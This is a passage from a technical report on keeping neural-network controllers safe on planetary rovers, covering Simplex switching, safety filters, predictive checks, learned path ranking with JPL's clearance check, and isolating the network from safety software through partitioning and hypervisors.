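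Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine, with an older, trusted controller ready to take over. A neural network is a natural candidate for the new software.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applies the idea to a simulated rover, a disk with a radius of 10 cm that senses distances and can only move forwards. A state counts as recoverable if the backup controller can brake to a stop at a set distance from every obstacle. After stopping, the backup controller turns the rover to a new heading, which is sensible because the network then restarts from a different view and may output a command the monitor can accept. The corridor rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* is a physical counterpart that had to reach the far end from random starting points without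 touching the walls.

### Handing control back

An unlatched switch returns control to the network as soon as the monitor's checks pass again. If the switch is latched, the backup controller stays in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time elapsing or an operator giving approval.

Several designs use a stricter test for returning control to the network than for letting it keep control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup controller to run for a minimum time so that the vehicle can stabilise first. *SOTER*, by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, uses two nested regions. The robot must always stay in the outer, safe region, and the backup controller must bring it into a smaller, "safer" region before the network gets control back. If a robot in the smaller region can't leave the outer one before the next check, returning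 control is provably safe.

A backup controller that only brakes may not be enough for such a design. Suppose the release condition requires the example rover to be at least 0.3 m from the line. The rover is at 0.25 m, and braking cannot move it further away, so a latched switch would hold it there until someone on Earth intervened. To satisfy Desai and colleagues' condition, the backup controller would have to reverse the rover away from the line. Reversing over ground it has just crossed may be reasonable, but engineers would then have to verify the reversing manoeuvre as well as the braking.

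### Finding the nearest safe command

A filter changes the network's command as little as safety allows. In the example, it chooses the speed u that minimises (u − 0.2)² while leaving enough room to drive for one period and then brake:

0.5u + u²/(2 × 0.1) ≤ 0.25

This is the same as 5u² + 0.5u − 0.25 ≤ 0. The largest speed that satisfies it is

u = (−0.5 + √(0.25 + 5))/10 ≈ 0.179 m/s

The filter therefore allows about 0.18 m/s, almost as fast as the network commanded. Half a second later the rover has covered 9 cm and is 16 cm from the line, which is its braking distance. The filter must then command full braking, and the rover stops at the line about 1.8 seconds later.

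Stopping exactly at the limit leaves no room for error, so engineers usually want the filter to act earlier and more gently. They can do this with a barrier condition. Let h be the stopping margin, d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the line, v is the speed and a is the available braking. If the filter commands an acceleration w, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + w/a). The barrier condition is

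−v(1 + w/a) + αh ≥ 0

where α is a positive number chosen by the engineers. It says that the margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it runs out. For a moving rover, the condition can be rearranged as

w ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

If α = 1 per second and the rover is moving at 0.1 m/s, then with a margin of 10 cm, w can be at most zero, so the rover may hold its speed but not increase it. With 5 cm left, it must brake at half strength, and with no margin left it must brake fully. Inside the safe set, full braking always satisfies the condition because it makes the first term zero, so the filter can always find a permitted command. Hobbs and colleagues give the same condition for a = 1, with the margin multiplied by two.

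A partition that acts every half-second needs a stepwise version of this condition. For example, engineers could let the margin shrink by at most half in each period. The rover in the example is then allowed about 0.12 m/s at first instead of 0.18, and afterwards it slows with only about half of its braking power. Hobbs and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between a gradual response that starts early and an abrupt one that starts near the boundary.

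For a network with several outputs, the filter minimises the combined squared change, usually by solving a quadratic program. One of ERNEST's three outputs is in metres per second and the other two are in degrees per second, so engineers would have to decide how much turning counts as one unit of driving. The nearest command may also be a poor one. During a crawl the yaw joint and the wheels work together, so a filter that slowed only the wheels could spoil the movement while barely changing the command.

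Hobbs and colleagues note that, of their four algorithms, only the filter with an explicitly defined safe set needs no backup controller. They still advise having one, in case an unmodelled effect pushes the system out of the safe set and the optimisation has no solution.

### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

A predictive check simulates one period of the network's command followed by the whole backup manoeuvre, and passes the command only if the rover would come to rest without breaking a limit. This method doesn't require a formula for the safe set.

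For the rover in the example, the simulation gives this path:

| Time | Speed | Distance to the line | Simulated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 m/s | 25 cm | Network's command |
| 0.5 s | 0.20 m/s | 15 cm | Braking begins |
| 1.0 s | 0.15 m/s | 6.25 cm | Braking |
| 1.5 s | 0.10 m/s | 0 cm | Braking |
| 2.0 s | 0.05 m/s | −3.75 cm | Braking |
| 2.5 s | 0 m/s | −5 cm | Stopped |

The simulated rover stops 5 cm past the line, so the check rejects the command and the real rover stays still. The switch gave the same result because it uses the same braking model. Hobbs and colleagues also found near-identical behaviour when they tried both versions of Simplex on one simple problem.

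A predictive check could also test slower speeds before giving up. At 0.15 m/s, the rover would drive 7.5 cm and brake over another 11.25 cm, stopping about 6 cm short of the line. The results for the example are therefore:

| Method | Speed sent to the motors | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp at 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | Rover crosses the line after 1.25 s |
| Simplex switch | 0 | Rover stays still |
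| Nearest safe command | 0.18 m/s | Rover stops at the line |
| Predictive check | 0 | Rover stays still |
| Predictive check that also tries 0.15 m/s | 0.15 m/s | Rover can still stop 6 cm short of the line |

Simulation also loosens the requirements on the backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the partition can store the last backup path that passed the check. If the backup controller later fails to produce a path that passes, the machine follows the stored one to its safe end. Even a neural network could then propose the backup paths, as long as verified software checks each one. However, simulation errors tend to grow with the length of the simulation, so this works better for a two-second stop than for a two-minute retreat across sand.

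Auto GCAS, which F-16s have carried since autumn 2014, is a predictive switch. It predicts the path of its fixed recovery manoeuvre, which includes a 5 g pull-up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. If the path intersects the buffered terrain, the system takes control, then returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

### Several limits at once

A rover must respect more than one limit, and each may need its own monitor and backup controller. In SOTER, a programming framework for such systems, a programmer declares a primary controller, a backup controller and a safety requirement for each module. The compiler checks that the three fit together before it generates the switching program. Desai and colleagues prove that modules passing these checks keep their guarantees when combined.

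SOTER protected a surveillance drone with three modules, which planned routes, followed them and landed the drone before its battery ran out. In simulation and on a real drone, the protected software avoided collisions even with bugs deliberately added to the primary controller. However, the SOTER paper assumes that every obstacle is fixed and known in advance, that there is no wind, and that the drone's estimate of its position is accurate within stated bounds. Few of these assumptions hold for a rover on unfamiliar soil.

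Modules can also depend on each other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a small ground rover called Quickbot, whose mission planner switches to a recharge controller when the battery is low. This controller sends the rover to the last power station it detected, on the assumption that the trip will use no more than a certain amount of energy. The ordinary navigation controller can't guarantee this limit, so navigation has to switch to a verified backtracking controller at the same moment. The designers hardwired a signal from one switch to the other to ensure this.

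Two monitors may also trigger at the same time and require different responses. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which runs the framework on the Robot Operating System, the programmers set the priorities of two simulated ground robots by hand, with collision avoidance first, then staying inside the permitted area, then battery charge. The order hardly matters if braking is the right response to every danger, but if one backup controller brakes and another drives to a charger, someone has to decide which danger is worse. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may violate another limit while doing so.

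### Ranking paths with a network and checking them with geometry

JPL's learned path ranking bounds a network in another way, because a fixed clearance check still decides which paths are safe.

Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, tested this with Perseverance's ENav planner. In their set-up, each path starts with one of 14 turns on the spot (including no turn), followed by two 3 m arcs, each with 11 possible curvatures, which gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths. The clearance check, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), examines the rover's position at regular intervals along a path. Each evaluation takes an estimated 10 to 20 milliseconds on the RAD750, Perseverance's flight processor. Checking every path would take over three minutes, so the ranking matters. If ENav needs more than 275 evaluations, the rover may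 finish its current movement and have to wait. Abcouwer and colleagues call this "overthinking".

Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, explain how ACE works. Calculating exactly how a six-wheeled rover settles on rough ground takes many rounds of computation, so ACE calculates the worst case instead:

1. For each wheel, it draws a box on the map that contains every place the wheel could touch the ground.
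2. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each box.
3. It uses the geometry of the suspension to turn these heights into limits on the rover's tilt, suspension angles and ground clearance.
4. It rejects the position if any worst-case value breaks a limit, or if the ground heights in a wheel's box vary too much.

For example, if the left side of a rover could be up to 20 cm higher than the right side and the two sides are 2 m apart, the roll could be as much as arcsin(0.2/2) = 5.7 degrees. ACE uses that figure even if the wheel passes beside the rock. It doesn't need to try every height in between, because a higher wheel always changes the angles in the same direction. The running time is therefore the same on any terrain, which is useful in a safety check.

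Otsu and colleagues drove a test rover called Athena for 130 m on a slope and compared its measured state with ACE's limits. All the values were within the limits in 98.74% of samples. The worst errors, 3.2 degrees of pitch and 1.2 cm of clearance, came from the stereo cameras. When the team added a 15 mm margin to the measured ground heights, all the values were within the limits in every sample. This is good evidence that the geometry is right and that camera error is the main problem, although 130 m on one slope can't show that 15 mm is always enough. The team also spent 42 days testing ACE on Scarecrow, a rover with nearly the same suspension and wheels as Perseverance, but analysed those drives mostly by observation rather than statistics.

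Abcouwer and colleagues trained the ranking network on 9,500 maps of artificial terrain and tested it on another 2,500, where it predicted ACE's verdict correctly 95.3% of the time. That is accurate enough for ranking paths, but would be too unreliable for deciding which ones are safe. In all the simulated experiments, no run failed because the rover broke a safety limit; every failure was a timeout or a rover that couldn't find a path.

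Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022), in *MLNav*, give the full results for complex terrain:

| Planner | Success rate | ACE evaluations per planning cycle | Overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ENav | 69.9% | 377 | 20.0% |
| Learned ranking | 72.5% | 283 | 7.1% |
| Learned ranking, stopping at the first safe path | 69.3% | 90 | 6.5% |
| The same, with 4,050 paths to choose from | 73.9% | 142 | 10.3% |
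| The same, planning 9 m ahead instead of 6 m | 59.9% | 164 | 15.6% |
| The same, with another design of path tree | 78.8% | 317 | 12.6% |

The network's clearest benefit is speed. Stopping at the first safe path cut evaluations by three quarters, with about the same success rate as standard ENav. The version with the highest success rate, 78.8%, needed only 16% fewer evaluations than ENav. On real terrain data from Perseverance, Daftry and colleagues report ten times fewer evaluations, even though the network had been trained only on artificial terrain.

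Abcouwer and colleagues estimated the time saved by counting ACE evaluations. They did not include the time the flight computer would need to run the 130 MB network. If the network runs slowly, the advantage could disappear.

The safety of this arrangement depends entirely on ACE, which mostly checks the terrain's shape, so a smooth slope of loose soil like Summerland Trail could pass all its tests. Abcouwer and colleagues also suspect that ACE approves narrow paths that stop being safe once the wheels slip. Still, this is the most convincing way to use a network in rover navigation so far, because engineers can replace or retrain the network without changing ACE. It doesn't transfer directly to ERNEST, whose network gives one command at a time rather than ranking a list. A network that proposed several commands, each followed by a predictive check, would be closer to this arrangement.

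### Chatter and excess caution

A switch that alternates between two controllers can make a machine jerk. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment.

The rover at the keep-out line stayed still because the monitor calculated as if it would reach 0.2 m/s at once. Suppose the monitor instead uses the rover's actual acceleration of only 0.1 m/s². An unlatched switch now lets the rover speed up for three periods, to 0.15 m/s. The monitor then rejects the next command, because it would leave the rover 5 cm from the line with a braking distance of 20 cm. The rover brakes for three periods and stops 2.5 cm from the line. The monitor allows a small movement from a standstill, so the rover starts again, brakes again and stops at the line.

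With the more accurate model, the rover advanced 25 cm instead of standing still, so some excess caution comes from crude assumptions rather than from the method. The model also caused the second start. Engineers can prevent such restarts by adding a dwell time, setting a stricter condition for returning control, or blending the two commands near the boundary. *Neural Simplex Architecture* includes an adjustable parameter for reducing back-and-forth switching. A filter with a barrier condition avoids most chatter but needs more computation.

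Otsu and colleagues measured how much caution hurts a planner's performance. They compared ACE with an ideal planner that knew exactly how the rover would settle, and with a version of GESTALT, the software on earlier Mars rovers, which treats every rock as if it were wider by the rover's radius. On simulated ground with 10% of its surface covered by rocks, GESTALT reached the goal in only 40% of runs, and at 15% it never did. ACE is also cautious, but it is far more useful because its caution depends on the ground. It succeeded in at least 95% of runs up to 15% rock cover, mainly because it lets the rover straddle rocks. At 20%, its success rate dropped sharply and its successful routes were 33% longer than a straight line, compared with 3% for the ideal planner, which always found a path.

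A monitor that checks further ahead can also be more cautious. In *SOTER on ROS*, a drone stayed further from the walls when its monitor checked more of the upcoming waypoints, because the monitor took over if any of them was too close to a wall.

The designers of Auto GCAS treated unnecessary interventions as a safety problem. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. A rover's operators might react to repeated false stops by widening the limits, which would have much the same effect as turning the system off.

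### Training with the filter in place

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a filter doesn't have to make a learned controller worse at its job.

The proof shows that the best policy trained behind the filter is exactly as good as the best policy that never breaks a safety rule. The filter is perfect, meaning it overrules a command only if the command could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. It therefore passes every command from the best safe policy unchanged, so training behind the filter can do at least as well as that policy. Training can't do better, because the filter makes every policy safe.

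The theorem requires training to start inside the safe set, the physics and rewards to stay constant, the learning method to converge, and the same filter to run during and after training. It covers what the policy eventually achieves, but not how long that takes. A rover would violate at least two of the theorem's conditions, since nobody has a perfect filter for loose soil, and wheels change the ground they drive on.

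Oh and colleagues tested less perfect filters on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and following a circle inside walls. One filter, a predictive check that used stopping as the known safe state, allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another used a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred under two training methods without filters. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. The results are encouraging, but a simulated robot that can always stop safely on a flat floor is close to the easiest case for a filter.

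Training behind a filter has a less obvious drawback. If the rover in the example is rewarded for the speed it actually drives, a network that commands 0.2 m/s and has it reduced to 0.18 receives the same reward as one that commands 0.18. Training therefore doesn't favor safe commands, and the network can come to rely on the filter. This doesn't matter if the filter is perfect, but with an imperfect one, frequent corrections shorten the rover's expected life, as in the earlier example of a network that triggers the backup controller 50 times a sol. The network would also be dangerous with a weaker filter or none.

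A penalty for triggering the partition can counter this. *Neural Simplex Architecture* retrains its network with a reward of 10,000 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20,000 for any command that triggers the switch. If the filter were perfect, such a penalty wouldn't lower the best performance training can reach, because the best safe policy never triggers the filter. The penalty is therefore easy to recommend, although a large one may make the network overly cautious early in training.

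### Shield-Loco and the cost of computing for longer

In an experiment on a four-legged robot, *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) filters the places where the robot is supposed to put its feet. A learned policy then moves the legs to those places, updating 50 times a second. The filter has no verified backup controller and takes a long time to compute.

The filter simulates the next few footsteps in full physical detail. If it predicts a collision, it tries hundreds of alternative sequences and picks one that avoids obstacles, keeps the robot walking and stays close to the original plan. This takes a few tenths of a second on a powerful graphics card, so the robot keeps following its previous plan in the meantime.

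In simulated clutter, the filter reduced violations substantially, and by more than two traditional filters that treated the robot as a simple vehicle. It didn't eliminate them. The robot was still touching an obstacle in about 30 time steps on average, mostly because a leg hit something while swinging towards a safe foothold. For one of the three search methods, the results changed with the number of search rounds as follows:

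| Search rounds | Violations in the plan | Actual violations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 130 ms |
| 3 | 9.1 | 28.6 | 259 ms |
| 6 | 6.5 | 45.8 | 639 ms |

Six rounds gave the safest plans but the most collisions, because the robot had moved by the time a plan was ready. Shirwatkar and colleagues believe that any predictive filter running alongside the controller in this way faces the same trade-off. At full speed, ERNEST would travel 13 cm in 639 milliseconds.

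All the runs on a real robot succeeded, but the conditions were favourable. The ground was flat, the filter knew the shape and position of every obstacle in advance, and an external computer connected by cable did the calculations. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety. A rover could use a filter like this to improve the network's commands, but it would still need a simpler check afterwards, with a backup controller that is ready before the search finishes.

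## Isolating the network from the safety functions on the rover's computer

A monitor can calculate correctly and still lose the rover if the network's software delays it, overwrites its memory or reaches the motors by another route. Take the earlier rover that drives towards a rock at 0.2 m/s and can brake at 0.1 m/s². Its monitor rejects the network's command when the rock is 0.25 m away, which leaves 5 cm to spare. Any of these faults would cause a collision:

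- The network's software keeps the processor busy, so the monitor runs half a second late. The rover starts braking 0.15 m from the rock and hits it at 0.1 m/s.
- The network's software accidentally writes to the monitor's memory and changes the braking figure from 0.1 to 1 m/s². The monitor now calculates a braking distance of 2 cm instead of 20, passes two more commands, and the rover hits the rock at 0.17 m/s.
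- The network's software can command the motors itself. The monitor's rejection has no effect, and the rover hits the rock at full speed.

Whether the safety partition acts in time and alone commands the motors therefore depends on the rover's computer. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a failure to isolate software functions, in which a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

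Neural networks make the problem worse because they usually run in large frameworks with many third-party libraries, on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* points out that developers tune these frameworks and the chips that accelerate them for average speed, so the slowest runs can take far longer than usual.

### Isolation in space and in time

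A partition is a share of a computer's memory, devices and processor time that engineers reserve for one piece of software. Isolation in space means software in one partition can't change another partition's program or private data, or command its devices. Isolation in time means software in one partition can't affect when, how regularly or for how long another partition uses a shared resource such as the processor.

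Rushby proposes a benchmark for both: faults should spread no further than if each partition had its own computer and all communication ran over dedicated lines. His more easily tested version requires that software in one partition behave and perform the same whatever runs in the others. Engineers could then test the monitor with the network's partition empty, and the results would still apply after they install or retrain the network. The one necessary exception is the command the network is supposed to send.

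Hardware enforces most of the spatial isolation, which is the separation of memory and devices between partitions. The processor runs ordinary software in a restricted mode, where a memory management unit checks every memory access against a set of tables. Only a small, trusted program can change those tables. If the network's software tries to write to the monitor's memory, the hardware blocks it. Programs often command devices by writing to particular memory addresses, so the same tables can reserve the motors for the safety partition.

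To isolate the partitions in time, the trusted program can run them in a fixed cycle. Suppose that in every 100 ms the monitor gets the first 20 ms and the network gets the other 80. If the network's program enters an endless loop, a timer interrupts it after 80 ms and the monitor runs on schedule. But a sensor reading that arrives just after the monitor's turn has to wait 80 ms. A rover moving at 0.2 m/s travels 1.6 cm in that time, which engineers have to add to its clearance.

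The trusted program can be a hypervisor or a partitioned operating system. A hypervisor gives each partition something close to its own computer, so the network can run on Linux while the monitor runs on a small real-time operating system or without an operating system. A partitioned operating system provides the partitions itself, and every application has to use it. Bredereke, in *A Survey of Time and Space Partitioning for Space Avionics*, suspects that the partitioned operating system usually takes more effort to verify because it contains more functions.

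On a chip with several processor cores, a hypervisor can also give each partition its own cores permanently, so neither waits for a turn. *Jiao* (2026), a study of this static partitioning in robots, reports that isolation made the timing of a control loop running 1,000 times a second much more regular and reduced the longest delays.

### Gaps in the isolation

Separate cores still share parts of the chip. If they share a cache (a small, fast memory), the network can push the monitor's data out of it, which slows the monitor because it has to fetch the data again. Bredereke describes shared caches as an open problem for isolation in time. The European project MultiPARTES avoided this problem by running time-critical programs on several simple, independent processors within the same system.

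Direct memory access can create another gap in the isolation because it lets a device such as a camera write data straight to memory without going through the processor. Unless additional hardware checks those writes, a faulty camera driver could direct them into the monitor's memory. Littlefield-Lawwill and Kinnan (2008), in *System considerations for robust time and space partitioning in Integrated Modular Avionics*, name direct memory access, interrupts and input/output as common features that can break both kinds of isolation.

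Radiation can also corrupt the isolation mechanism. If it flips a bit in the tables that translate memory addresses, one partition's accesses may systematically land in another's memory. Rushby therefore recommends a memory management unit that tolerates such faults or that only checks addresses without translating them, so that a violation would take two faults at once. This matters more on Mars than in an aircraft, so rover engineers should consider it when choosing a processor.

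### ARINC 653 in aircraft and spacecraft

ARINC 653 is an aviation standard for the interface between applications and a partitioned operating system. Each partition receives a fixed area of memory and a fixed amount of processor time. The Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 use this type of architecture, which lets one computer run functions of different importance without developers having to certify all of them to the strictest level. Similarly, on a rover, only the safety partition and the software that isolates it would need the most rigorous checks.

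Following the standard doesn't guarantee good isolation. Rapita Systems, a software verification company, quotes a warning about this from the standard, which defines what partitioning should do but not how to implement it properly.

ESA adapted the approach in its IMA for Space project. Windsor (2012), in *IMA-SP*, describes a kernel that runs partitions in a fixed cycle on LEON2 and LEON3 space processors, with an interface derived from ARINC 653. According to Bredereke, the older LEON2 has only two registers for blocking writes, so a hypervisor can stop one partition from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it. That is enough for a rover's monitor, because its data doesn't need to be kept secret. The LEON3 has a full memory management unit and can block both reads and writes.

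The hypervisor is XtratuM, which its developers wrote for systems that mix critical and less critical software. ESA's *New hypervisor system for use on future missions* (2020) reports work to make a version ready for spacecraft. In 2018, Bredereke wrote that no such concept had yet proved itself in practice in space, but XtratuM has since been adopted for a planetary rover. RTEMS's *MMX Rover* states that the rover for the Martian Moons eXploration mission, scheduled to launch in 2026, runs the RTEMS real-time operating system on top of XtratuM.

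The IDEFIX rover will explore Mars's moon Phobos. *The DLR Autonomous Navigation Experiment with the IDEFIX Rover* describes an onboard navigation module that the German Aerospace Center is developing for it as a technology demonstration. IDEFIX is good evidence that a rover can carry a partitioning hypervisor, but not that a safety partition can supervise a neural network, which engineers have so far tried only on Earth.

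### Two virtual machines on a small rover

Nesti and colleagues did try it, on the corridor rover mentioned earlier. They mounted a single computer board on an AgileX Scout Mini, a small commercial rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. A hypervisor called CLARE divides the board into two virtual machines, each with its own processor cores, memory and ports:

| | Safe side | Network's side |
|---|---|---|
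| Processor cores | 2 | 2 |
| Operating system | Minimal Ubuntu Linux | Standard Ubuntu Linux |
| Sensor | LiDAR | Camera |
| Motors | Sole access | No access |
| Internet | No | Yes |
| Main programs | Monitor and backup controller | Neural network |

LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses. This one completes ten scans a second, so the whole system runs in a 100 ms cycle:

1. The safe side reads up to 300,000 LiDAR points, discards those higher than the rover and reduces the rest to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side.
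2. It writes the distances to a buffer that the network's side can read but not change.
3. The network turns the three distances into a forward speed and a turning speed. It writes them to a second buffer, which the safe side can only read.
4. The safe side reads the command, applies its limits and drives the motors. A timer restricts how long it waits for the network.

The camera only has to detect a QR code that marks the end of the course. Nesti and colleagues kept camera images out of the safety functions because lighting affects them and distance estimates from cameras are less accurate.

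Three zones surround the rover. The outermost has a speed limit of 1.5 m/s, the middle one has a limit of 1 m/s, and an obstacle in the innermost triggers the stop. When there are no obstacles in any zone, the safe side passes the network's command unchanged.

To test the zones, the team replaced the network's output with a constant command close to 3 m/s and sent the rover towards a wall. The zones slowed the rover in steps and stopped it before it reached the wall. In another test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the safe side triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. At the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s, the rover travels 10 cm in that time.

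The team also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's output, so the network could command speeds of up to 2 m/s. It had never trained at such speeds, and the rover weaved from side to side. The safety partition capped the rover's speed in the bends and whenever it came too close to a wall. The rover reached the end of the 20 m course without needing to stop.

The isolation added almost no delay. Nesti and colleagues sent a 64-byte message from the safe side to the network's side and back 10,000 times, and over 99% of the round trips took 10 microseconds or less, a ten-thousandth of the 100 ms cycle. They also measured the safe side's full task 3,000 times, including the wait for the network, and every run finished within 100 ms.

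### What the corridor tests establish

The experiment shows that one small board can run a network and its monitor at the same time, with only the monitor controlling the motors. It is much weaker evidence that the rover would always stop in time. The tests were individual demonstrations in a laboratory corridor, and Nesti and colleagues tuned the zones to the corridor's floor without proving that the zones leave enough room to brake.

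The side zones depend on a speed limit that an attacker can remove. Nesti and colleagues kept the zones small because the corridor is only about 2 m wide, and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They argue that the small zones are sufficient because the network can't command more than 1 m/s. But the last layer of the network, on the untrusted side, sets that limit, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover happened to get through, but the safety argument for the side zones no longer applied. A fixed clamp at 1 m/s on the safe side would solve this problem.

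The attack also didn't test the isolation itself. It multiplied the network's output by two, and the safe side handled the result like any other fast command. Nobody tried to overwrite the monitor's memory, overload the memory that both sides share or take control of the port to the motors. CLARE has features to prevent such interference, including a divided cache and reserved memory bandwidth, but the rover tests don't measure how well they work. Three of the seven researchers have financial ties to Accelerat, the company behind CLARE, which makes an independent attack on the hypervisor more desirable but is no reason to doubt the measurements.

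The choice of Linux for both sides is harder to defend. The hypervisor can stop the network from delaying the monitor, but it can't stop the monitor's own operating system from doing so. The safe side also ran ROS 2, a large collection of robot software that Nesti and colleagues acknowledge sometimes behaved unexpectedly. They chose this software because drivers for the LiDAR and motors already existed. By the earlier 3/n rule, if none of 3,000 independent runs were late, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% are late. At ten cycles a second, that limit would still allow one late cycle every 100 seconds on average.

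The rule that a person must release the rover after each stop would also have to change for Mars, where the rover could wait hours for each release.

### When the network misses its deadline

Nesti and colleagues tested the same architecture on an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. The pendulum needs much faster control, so the controller had to act every 4 ms. The safe side ran on Erika3, a small real-time operating system, with a single processor core.

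Across 10,000 samples, each step on the safe side took less than 4 microseconds. A complete exchange with the network on the Linux side took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The slowest exchange finished only 0.02 ms before the deadline, so a slightly larger network would probably have missed it at times.

The buffer from the network holds only the latest command, and the monitor checks whether that command is new. If it isn't, Linux has missed its deadline and the backup controller takes over.

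A safety partition on a planetary rover can treat a missing command as a rejected one. The proof still holds whether the network was slow, had crashed or was restarting, because the backup controller keeps the rover in the safe set. The partition must never wait for the network past the time when it has to act.

Repeating the network's last command can also be safe, but only if the monitor checks it again by predicting its effect from the rover's new position. The pendulum's monitor checks only where the pendulum is now, and Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a bad command could in principle carry it beyond recovery within one step. They left out the prediction to save computing time and because this never happened in their tests. An old command is more dangerous with this kind of monitor, so the check for new messages matters more.

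Missed deadlines also slow the rover down. If a network that runs twice a second, like ERNEST's, misses one deadline in 20, the rover brakes every ten seconds on average. On soft sand, such frequent stopping and starting could do more harm than the occasional bad command.

### Timing on space-grade processors

Space processors are slow because they have to withstand radiation. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) measured how long these processors take to run a learned controller and safety filters. The controller, which has two layers of 256 units, steers one spacecraft around another to inspect it. The filters search for the safe command closest to the controller's.

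The tests covered three commercial NVIDIA boards and the Unibap iX10, a radiation-tolerant computer. The table gives results for the iX10, with 10,000 runs per configuration. The typical time is the average of the middle half of the run times.

| Program | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.025 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Filter with a formula for the safe set | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
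| Filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre in 2 steps | 0.5 ms | 0.81 ms |
| Filter that simulates it in 20 steps | 5.5 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Filter with a general nonlinear solver, 10 s time step | 8 to 9 ms | 60,000 ms |

The solver stopped at 60 seconds only because Dunlap and colleagues had set that as its cut-off. Its occasional minute-long runs make it useless as a monitor, even though its typical time looks acceptable. Dunlap and colleagues recommend the filter that uses a formula, which is much more predictable.

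Even the longest measured time isn't a guaranteed maximum. When the network and the formula-based filter ran together, one run took 2.0 ms, over three times the sum of their separate maximums. On the least powerful NVIDIA board, the same filter typically took about 4 ms, but one run took 148 ms. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that everything except the nonlinear solver can run ten times a second, but the 148 ms run would have missed that 100 ms deadline. The NVIDIA tests used Python, which flight software would probably avoid, so the slow run is stronger evidence against relying on averages than against the filter.

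ERNEST's network has about four times as many parameters as the one in this study, so the iX10 could probably run it in under 1 ms, well within the 500 ms between runs. The monitor could easily need more computing than the network. JPL's clearance checks take 10 to 20 ms each on Perseverance's processor, so several would fit into each half-second, but building the terrain map they need also takes time.

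The iX10 is radiation-tolerant, which suits medium-length missions in low Earth orbit. Long missions generally need radiation-hardened chips, and Dunlap and colleagues didn't test any. JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports that a new radiation-hardened processor, in testing since February 2026, appears to have 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use, when the goal was 100 times. NASA intends to use it in rovers and other spacecraft once it passes certification.

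The new chip also has a hardware system for separating partitions, along with eight cores that support virtualization and vector units for AI, according to its manufacturer, Microchip (2024). Two cores can also run in lockstep, which would suit a monitor well. Both execute the same instructions, so the hardware can detect a fault, such as a bit flip in one core, when their results differ.

European researchers Solé i Bonet, Wolf and Kosmidis (2025) describe similar hardware in *A RISC-V Multicore and GPU SoC Platform with a Qualifiable Software Stack*. Their prototype combines a space-grade multicore processor with an AI accelerator and a graphics processor, and runs under the XtratuM hypervisor. They stress that software as well as hardware limits the use of such chips, because the software must be qualified before an institutional mission can fly it.

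### One shared computer or two separate ones

Engineers could avoid most of the difficulties of partitioning by giving the network its own computer. The two computers would share no cache, memory or processor time, and only the safety computer would be connected to the motors. Bredereke describes a similar arrangement for spacecraft, in which a slow, radiation-hardened computer handles the vital tasks and a much faster one, which crashes a few times a day, processes data. The only part of the fast computer that needs to be highly dependable is its connection to the rest of the spacecraft. On a rover, the safety computer would treat each crash of the network's computer as a series of missed deadlines.

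A separate board adds mass, power use and wiring, which is why Nesti and colleagues prefer a single board. But Rushby notes that partitioning doesn't protect against failure of the processor itself, so a hardware fault on a shared computer can disable the monitor and the network together. Motor controllers that brake when commands stop arriving would help wherever stopping is safe.

A monitor on a separate computer still depends on the network's computer if it gets its map from there. On the corridor rover, the safe side reads the LiDAR itself. Perseverance maps terrain from stereo images, and if the network's faster computer did that work and sent the finished map to the monitor, a fault on that computer could erase a rock from the map. The monitor, working correctly, would then approve a command to drive into the rock. The safety computer therefore has to build its own map or use a simpler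 sensor that it alone controls.

For the first rover that lets a network control its wheels, two computers seem the better choice if the mission can carry the extra mass. Their isolation is easier to demonstrate, and the network can run on a fast chip that doesn't need to be trusted. One shared computer will become more attractive if the new hardened processor passes certification and independent tests show that its partitions stay isolated from each other.

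## Limits that depend on the terrain, and cases where stopping is unsafe

Even a well-isolated safety partition protects the rover only if its limits suit the terrain. The earlier examples assumed that the rover could always brake at 0.1 m/s² and was safe once stopped, but neither assumption holds everywhere. On a steep slope, slightly looser ground can make braking useless. A rover can also slide, tip over or run out of power while its wheels are stopped.

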